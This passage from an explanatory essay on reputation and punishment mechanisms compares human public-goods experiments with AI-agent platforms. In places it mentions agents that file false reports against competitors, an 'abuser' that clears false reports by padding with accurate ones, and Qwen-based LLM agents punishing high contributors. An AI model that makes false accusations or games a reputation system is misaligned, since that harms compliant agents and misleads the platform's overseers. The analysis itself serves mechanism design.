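After 900 valid reports and 100 mistaken ones, the honest agent's reputation is about 0.06. It would take 12 reports from such agents to trigger one check, so the platform would in effect ignore its most experienced honest reporters. A new agent with no reports would have 12 times as much influence, which would give even honest agents a reason to start again under a new identity.

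These figures are calculated from the formula, and the simulations were too short to show the effect. At a 10% error rate, an agent that files one report per round for 15 rounds makes only one or two mistakes. A long-running platform could reach 1,000 reports quickly.

The checker's own errors have the same effect. If it wrongly rejects one accurate report in ten, a reporter that never makes a mistake loses its reputation just as fast.

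Honest reporters can also seem less reliable when compliance improves. Suppose an honest agent reports everything that looks like a violation, catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 10% of compliant acts. If half of all acts are violations, 10% of its reports are wrong. If only 5% of acts are violations, 68% of its reports are wrong, although its judgment is no worse. A mechanism tuned for frequent violations could therefore silence honest reporters once violations become rare.

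Letting old reports expire, as old violations must under graduated sanctions, would solve much of the problem. If only the last 20 reports count, the agent that errs 10% of the time stays at around 0.67, while the half-dishonest agent stays at around 0.07. An abuser could still clear its false reports, but only by filing accurate ones to replace them, because the window counts reports and not rounds.

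Another option is to count each rejected report k times, without escalation. An agent then stays above 2/3 in the long run if its share of rejected reports is below 1/(1 + 2k). Honest agents with a 10% error rate do so only if k is below 4.5, and those with a 25% error rate only if k is below 1.5. But an abuser can hide the same share of false reports among accurate ones. Ye and Steinhardt analyzed this rule mathematically but didn't include it in their main comparison.

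### Punishing those who cooperate

People also punish those who comply, even when they know exactly what everyone did. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008, *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each member could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In one condition, players could then pay one token to take three from another member.

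The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in some cities, but in others people punished generous contributors as harshly as free-riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The table gives average contributions in five of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
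|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised cooperation in only 11 of the 16 cities. Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against offences such as tax evasion.

Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment, since people punished in one round did more of it in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that competitive players may have punished to get ahead, because each punishment cost the target three times as much as it cost the punisher. This second motive resembles that of the agents that reported their competitors.

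The LLM agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* played this same game and did not cooperate more when they could punish. They ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. Three sizes clearly directed more punishment at high contributors, while the largest directed more at low contributors. Two of those three already did this in the first round, before anyone could have had a reason for revenge. An LLM agent may therefore punish the wrong targets without any motive that a platform could remove, which makes it more important to check reports independently.

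### Punishment based on unreliable records

Punishment based on poor evidence can do harm even without malice. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) found that when records contain errors, a moderate power to punish can leave a group worse off than no power to punish. Groups of three played 50 rounds. In each round, every player either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which gave each member of the group 10 tokens. In the noisy condition, the public record wrongly showed 10% of contributions as refusals.

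Some groups couldn't punish. In others, a player could pay one token to take three from another player, or six in a stronger version. The table gives the averages per player per round that Ambrus and Greiner reported.

| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
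| One token takes three | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| One token takes six | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With noisy records and regular punishment, people contributed more than twice as much as without punishment but earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment cost each player an average of about 5.7 tokens per round, including what punishers paid. The drop in earnings from 22.0 to 19.1 tokens was statistically significant in a regression that used all the rounds, but not in a simple comparison of groups.

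Contributors who were punished gave less in the next round, including those whose contribution the record had missed. Strong punishment largely avoided the loss because it made refusals to contribute rare, so players needed to punish less often. But it did no better overall than no punishment, and it might do much worse where errors are too frequent for deterrence to keep punishments rare.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied the accuracy of the evidence instead. Groups of four played the same basic game as Herrmann's. Each player saw a separate signal of every other member's contribution. The signal was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and otherwise showed a random number.

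People punished in 13% of cases when the signals were perfect, 18% when they were 90% accurate and 25% when they were 50% accurate, although the researchers had expected people to punish less when they couldn't trust the signals. Each punishment was slightly lighter when the signals were poor, but total punishment still rose.

When signals were 50% accurate, the option to punish raised contributions from 8.8 to 11.3 tokens but lowered earnings from 35.3 to 31.2, close to the 30 that players would earn if nobody contributed or punished. The higher contributions added about 1.5 tokens to each player's earnings per round, while punishment destroyed about 5.5. At 90% accuracy, contributions were almost as high as with perfect signals, but in the last five rounds groups achieved only 44% of the possible gain from cooperating, compared with 69% with perfect signals.

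Grechenig and colleagues conclude that weak evidence calls for high standards of proof, and that a lighter sanction is a poor substitute for better evidence. Idowu and colleagues, by contrast, want platforms to apply milder restrictions when evidence against an AI agent is weak. The experiment by Grechenig and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its punishments were irreversible and punishers paid for each one.

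In the theoretical model in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), punishment often leaves agents with lower payoffs than if everyone defected when they frequently misjudge each other or fail to act as they intend. Punishment works better when the main error is overlooking some free-riders, because this doesn't lead anyone to punish a cooperator.

### Audits and votes

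A platform that audits agents itself instead of relying on their reports can still do harm by auditing too often. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) simulates 120,000 agents that decide whether to apply to a firm. Half are qualified, and the rest would have to cheat to get in. Audits deter cheating but also wrongly penalize some qualified agents. Once audits are frequent enough to deter all cheating, more audits only drive qualified agents away.

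Frequent audits with light penalties can deter as well as rare audits with heavy ones, but the harm to a wrongly accused agent grows with the square of the penalty. If the platform doubles the audit rate and halves the penalty, deterrence stays the same and the total harm from false accusations falls by half, but the platform has to pay for twice as many audits. In the model, social welfare is highest at an intermediate audit rate and penalty, although the platform itself does best with the heaviest penalties.

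Groups can also require several members to agree before punishing anyone. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) found that punishment by majority vote led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, with both accurate and noisy records. This seems to be mainly because voting curbed antisocial punishment. Giving one player the sole power to punish may be less effective. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that it stopped the punishment of cooperators but didn't increase cooperation.

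A vote protects compliant agents only if most voters are honest and judge independently. If five honest voters each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a compliant agent, a majority will wrongly convict it 0.9% of the time. If two of the five are competitors who always vote to convict, the figure rises to 27%, and three such competitors can convict every time. In a population like Ye and Steinhardt's, where half the agents were non-compliant, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a hostile majority about half the time. Even an honest panel gives little protection if all five voters rely on the same faulty record.
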